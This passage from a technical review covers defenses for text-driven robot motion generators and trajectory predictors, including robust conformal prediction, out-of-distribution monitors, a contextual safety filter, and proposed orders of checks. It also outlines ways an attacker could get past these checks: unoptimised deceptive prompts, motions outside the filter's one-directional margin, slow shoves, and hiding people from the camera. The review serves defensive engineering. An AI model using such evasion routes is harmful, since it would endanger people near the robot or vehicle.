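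*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) restores the guarantee for image classifiers under attacks up to a fixed size. It uses randomised smoothing to bound how far an attack can change the score, and enlarges the prediction set to allow for that change. The method needs about 150 noisy copies of each small image, where earlier methods needed thousands. Thumm and colleagues' motion predictor takes 4.7 milliseconds per run, so 150 runs one after another would take 0.7 seconds, longer than the period it forecasts. Running the copies in parallel would reduce this time.

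A defender can also calibrate on attacked data. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, found that applying a suitable attack during calibration can keep coverage close to its target over a range of attack strengths. The defender would still have to anticipate the kind of attack.

Thumm and colleagues tested their image monitor on pictures of tigers and their motion monitor on poses in shuffled order. The monitors separated these from normal inputs almost perfectly (AUCs of 0.998 and 0.986), but the system was not tested against adversarial inputs. A deliberate attack could be much harder to detect. Their motion predictor extends HRI, and Medina and Loh roughly quadrupled HRI's error with small changes to its input. The image monitor also checks only one of the two camera views, so an attacker who alters the other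 has to evade only the motion monitor.

### Checking the generated motion

An output check can catch a punching motion however the attacker worded the prompt. In *CSF*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) developed contextual safety filtering, an output check that also accounts for who is nearby.

The builder writes each rule in plain language, for example that the robot must not strike a person. The generator then produces an unsafe reference motion from the rule and a safe one from a harmless version of the user's command. The margin shows how far the current motion x has moved from the safe reference s towards the unsafe reference u:

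margin = −(x − s) · (u − s) / ‖u − s‖

Suppose the safe and unsafe reference motions are 10 units apart. The safe one has a margin of 0, the unsafe one −10, and a motion halfway between them −5. If a motion's margin is negative, the filter replaces it with the nearest motion whose margin is zero. For three of the four generators tested, it also pulls the motion partway towards the safe reference. It does this while the generator is still running, so later steps can smooth out the correction.

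A rule applies only if the command resembles an unsafe one or a camera detects somebody the rule protects. The robot is allowed to punch a pillar when it is alone, but not when a person is in view. The harmless prompt "kick a ball" would pass any prompt filter, but this system blocks the kick if somebody is in view.

Yang and colleagues tested the filter on four generators (Kimodo, ECHO, MotionHiFlow and ARDY), using 28 pairs of unsafe and benign commands. They counted danger events, defined as sustained bursts of fast, extended movement by a hand or foot. The filter reduced these events by 90% on three generators and by 80% on ECHO. It also preserved 88% to 100% of benign motions.

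Under the generous definition used here, a motion counts as "preserved" if the filter changed it by no more than the generator's normal variation, or if the change moved it closer to the safe reference. On a separate scale of change, from 0 (no change) to 1 (standing still), the filter scored 0.21 on Kimodo and 0.64 on MotionHiFlow, so some benign motions changed a lot.

In trials on a Unitree G1 humanoid, the filter blocked punches when a person was present and allowed the same punch at a pillar. When somebody walked into view during an approved punch, the system blended the rest of the movement into a safe one. The paper does not give the number of trials.

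Yang and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack. Their deceptive prompts name a harmless target, but they did not optimise them against the filter. An attacker could look for a harmful motion that differs from the unsafe reference, since the margin measures movement in only one direction. A slow shove might also escape the test's definition of danger. Hiding the person from the camera would switch off a rule that the command did not trigger. Conversely, anyone can interrupt a robot's kick or punch by stepping into view.

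### What an output check misses

Safety rules don't catch motion that is wrong but harmless. An attacker can make a robot wave instead of handing over a cup, or ruin an animated walk, without breaking any rule. Catching these errors requires comparing the motion with what the user wanted, for example by scoring how well it fits the original prompt. That comparison won't help if the attacker controls the prompt.

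Where the filter can separate the body's path through the room from its pose, as it can on Kimodo and ARDY, it also lets the generator control the path. A robot could follow every rule about punching and still walk into somebody, so it also needs ordinary collision avoidance.

The output of trajectory predictors is harder to check because it describes another agent's movement. A forecast that a neighbouring car will change lanes is neither safe nor unsafe in itself. Software can reject forecasts that no car could follow, but it cannot identify a plausible but false forecast until the car has moved.

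### An order of checks for a text-driven robot

Nobody has tested the following combination as a whole. The quick prompt check comes first so that the system doesn't generate a motion it would reject anyway. The joint-limit check comes after the safety filter because the filter changes the motion.

| Step | If the check fails | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Encode the prompt and compare it with training prompts | Ask the user to reword it | 3 ms, almost all for encoding |
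| Generate the next eight frames | | 10.8 ms |
| Test whether the generator is unstable | Stand | 4.0 ms |
| Compare the motion with safe and unsafe references | Redirect the motion | 0.3–1.2 ms |
| Check joint positions, speeds and accelerations | Stand | 0.01 ms |
| Recheck the remaining motion if the scene changes | Blend into a safe motion | Not reported |

The safety filter times come from Yang and colleagues, and the other times come from Cho and colleagues, who used a different graphics card. Adding a millisecond for the controller that moves the joints brings the total to about 20 milliseconds. SafeFlow needs a new motion every 160 milliseconds, so there is time to spare, although the total excludes the camera software that detects people.

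The filter's effects on generation time and benign motions depend heavily on the generator. On Kimodo, the filter had to rebuild its references at every step, which increased the time to generate a four-second motion from 1.6 to 7.6 seconds. The filter changed benign motions most on MotionHiFlow, which works in a compressed latent space, as SafeFlow's generator does. A builder would need to measure this effect on SafeFlow before relying on the filter there.

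Thumm and colleagues' full pipeline takes about 66 milliseconds per frame, including 45 for the two monitors. The cameras deliver a frame every 40 milliseconds, so the system has to overlap its work on successive frames or skip some.

### An order of checks for a trajectory predictor

Physical checks should run on the recorded path before any smoothing, because smoothing would remove the evidence. Zhang and colleagues' acceleration rule flags many clean paths, so a flag at this stage should trigger only a mild response, such as smoothing.

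The next step is to average the predictions over noisy copies of the path. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* describes the method as requiring little computation but reports no running times. For Bahari and colleagues' pedestrian predictor, using 100 copies added only 0.03 seconds. The builder should first check that the noise doesn't make clean predictions much worse, as it did for some combinations of predictor and noise.

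The planner can then compare the model's forecast with a simple one in which the other car keeps its speed and direction. If the two disagree and the other car's observed path was flagged as suspicious, the planner can slow its own car down and leave more room for both forecasts.

Finally, a monitor compares each forecast with what the other car then does. The cumulative-sum monitor by Guo and Su takes 5.1 milliseconds to run. In tests on adversarial paths that did not target the monitor, it raised an alarm after 8 to 12 time steps, or four to six seconds at two positions per second. A three-second attack could therefore be over before the alarm. By the paper's definition, the monitor's false alarm rate of about 3.5% means one false alarm every 29 steps, although a separate test on synthetic sequences gave about one every 2,200 steps.

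The newer monitor in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* takes less than 0.01 milliseconds per step. In the paper's tests, altering the data by an average of half a metre raised prediction error by 148%. When set to catch 95% of the altered data, the monitor also flagged 24% of clean data on highways and 39% in dense city traffic. Neither paper implements the fallback that an alarm would trigger.

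With so many false alarms, that fallback should be gentle, such as a lower speed and a larger gap. Braking hard at every alarm would also give an attacker a second way to cause harm, since the false lane change that Zhang and colleagues demonstrated was harmful because it made the car brake hard.
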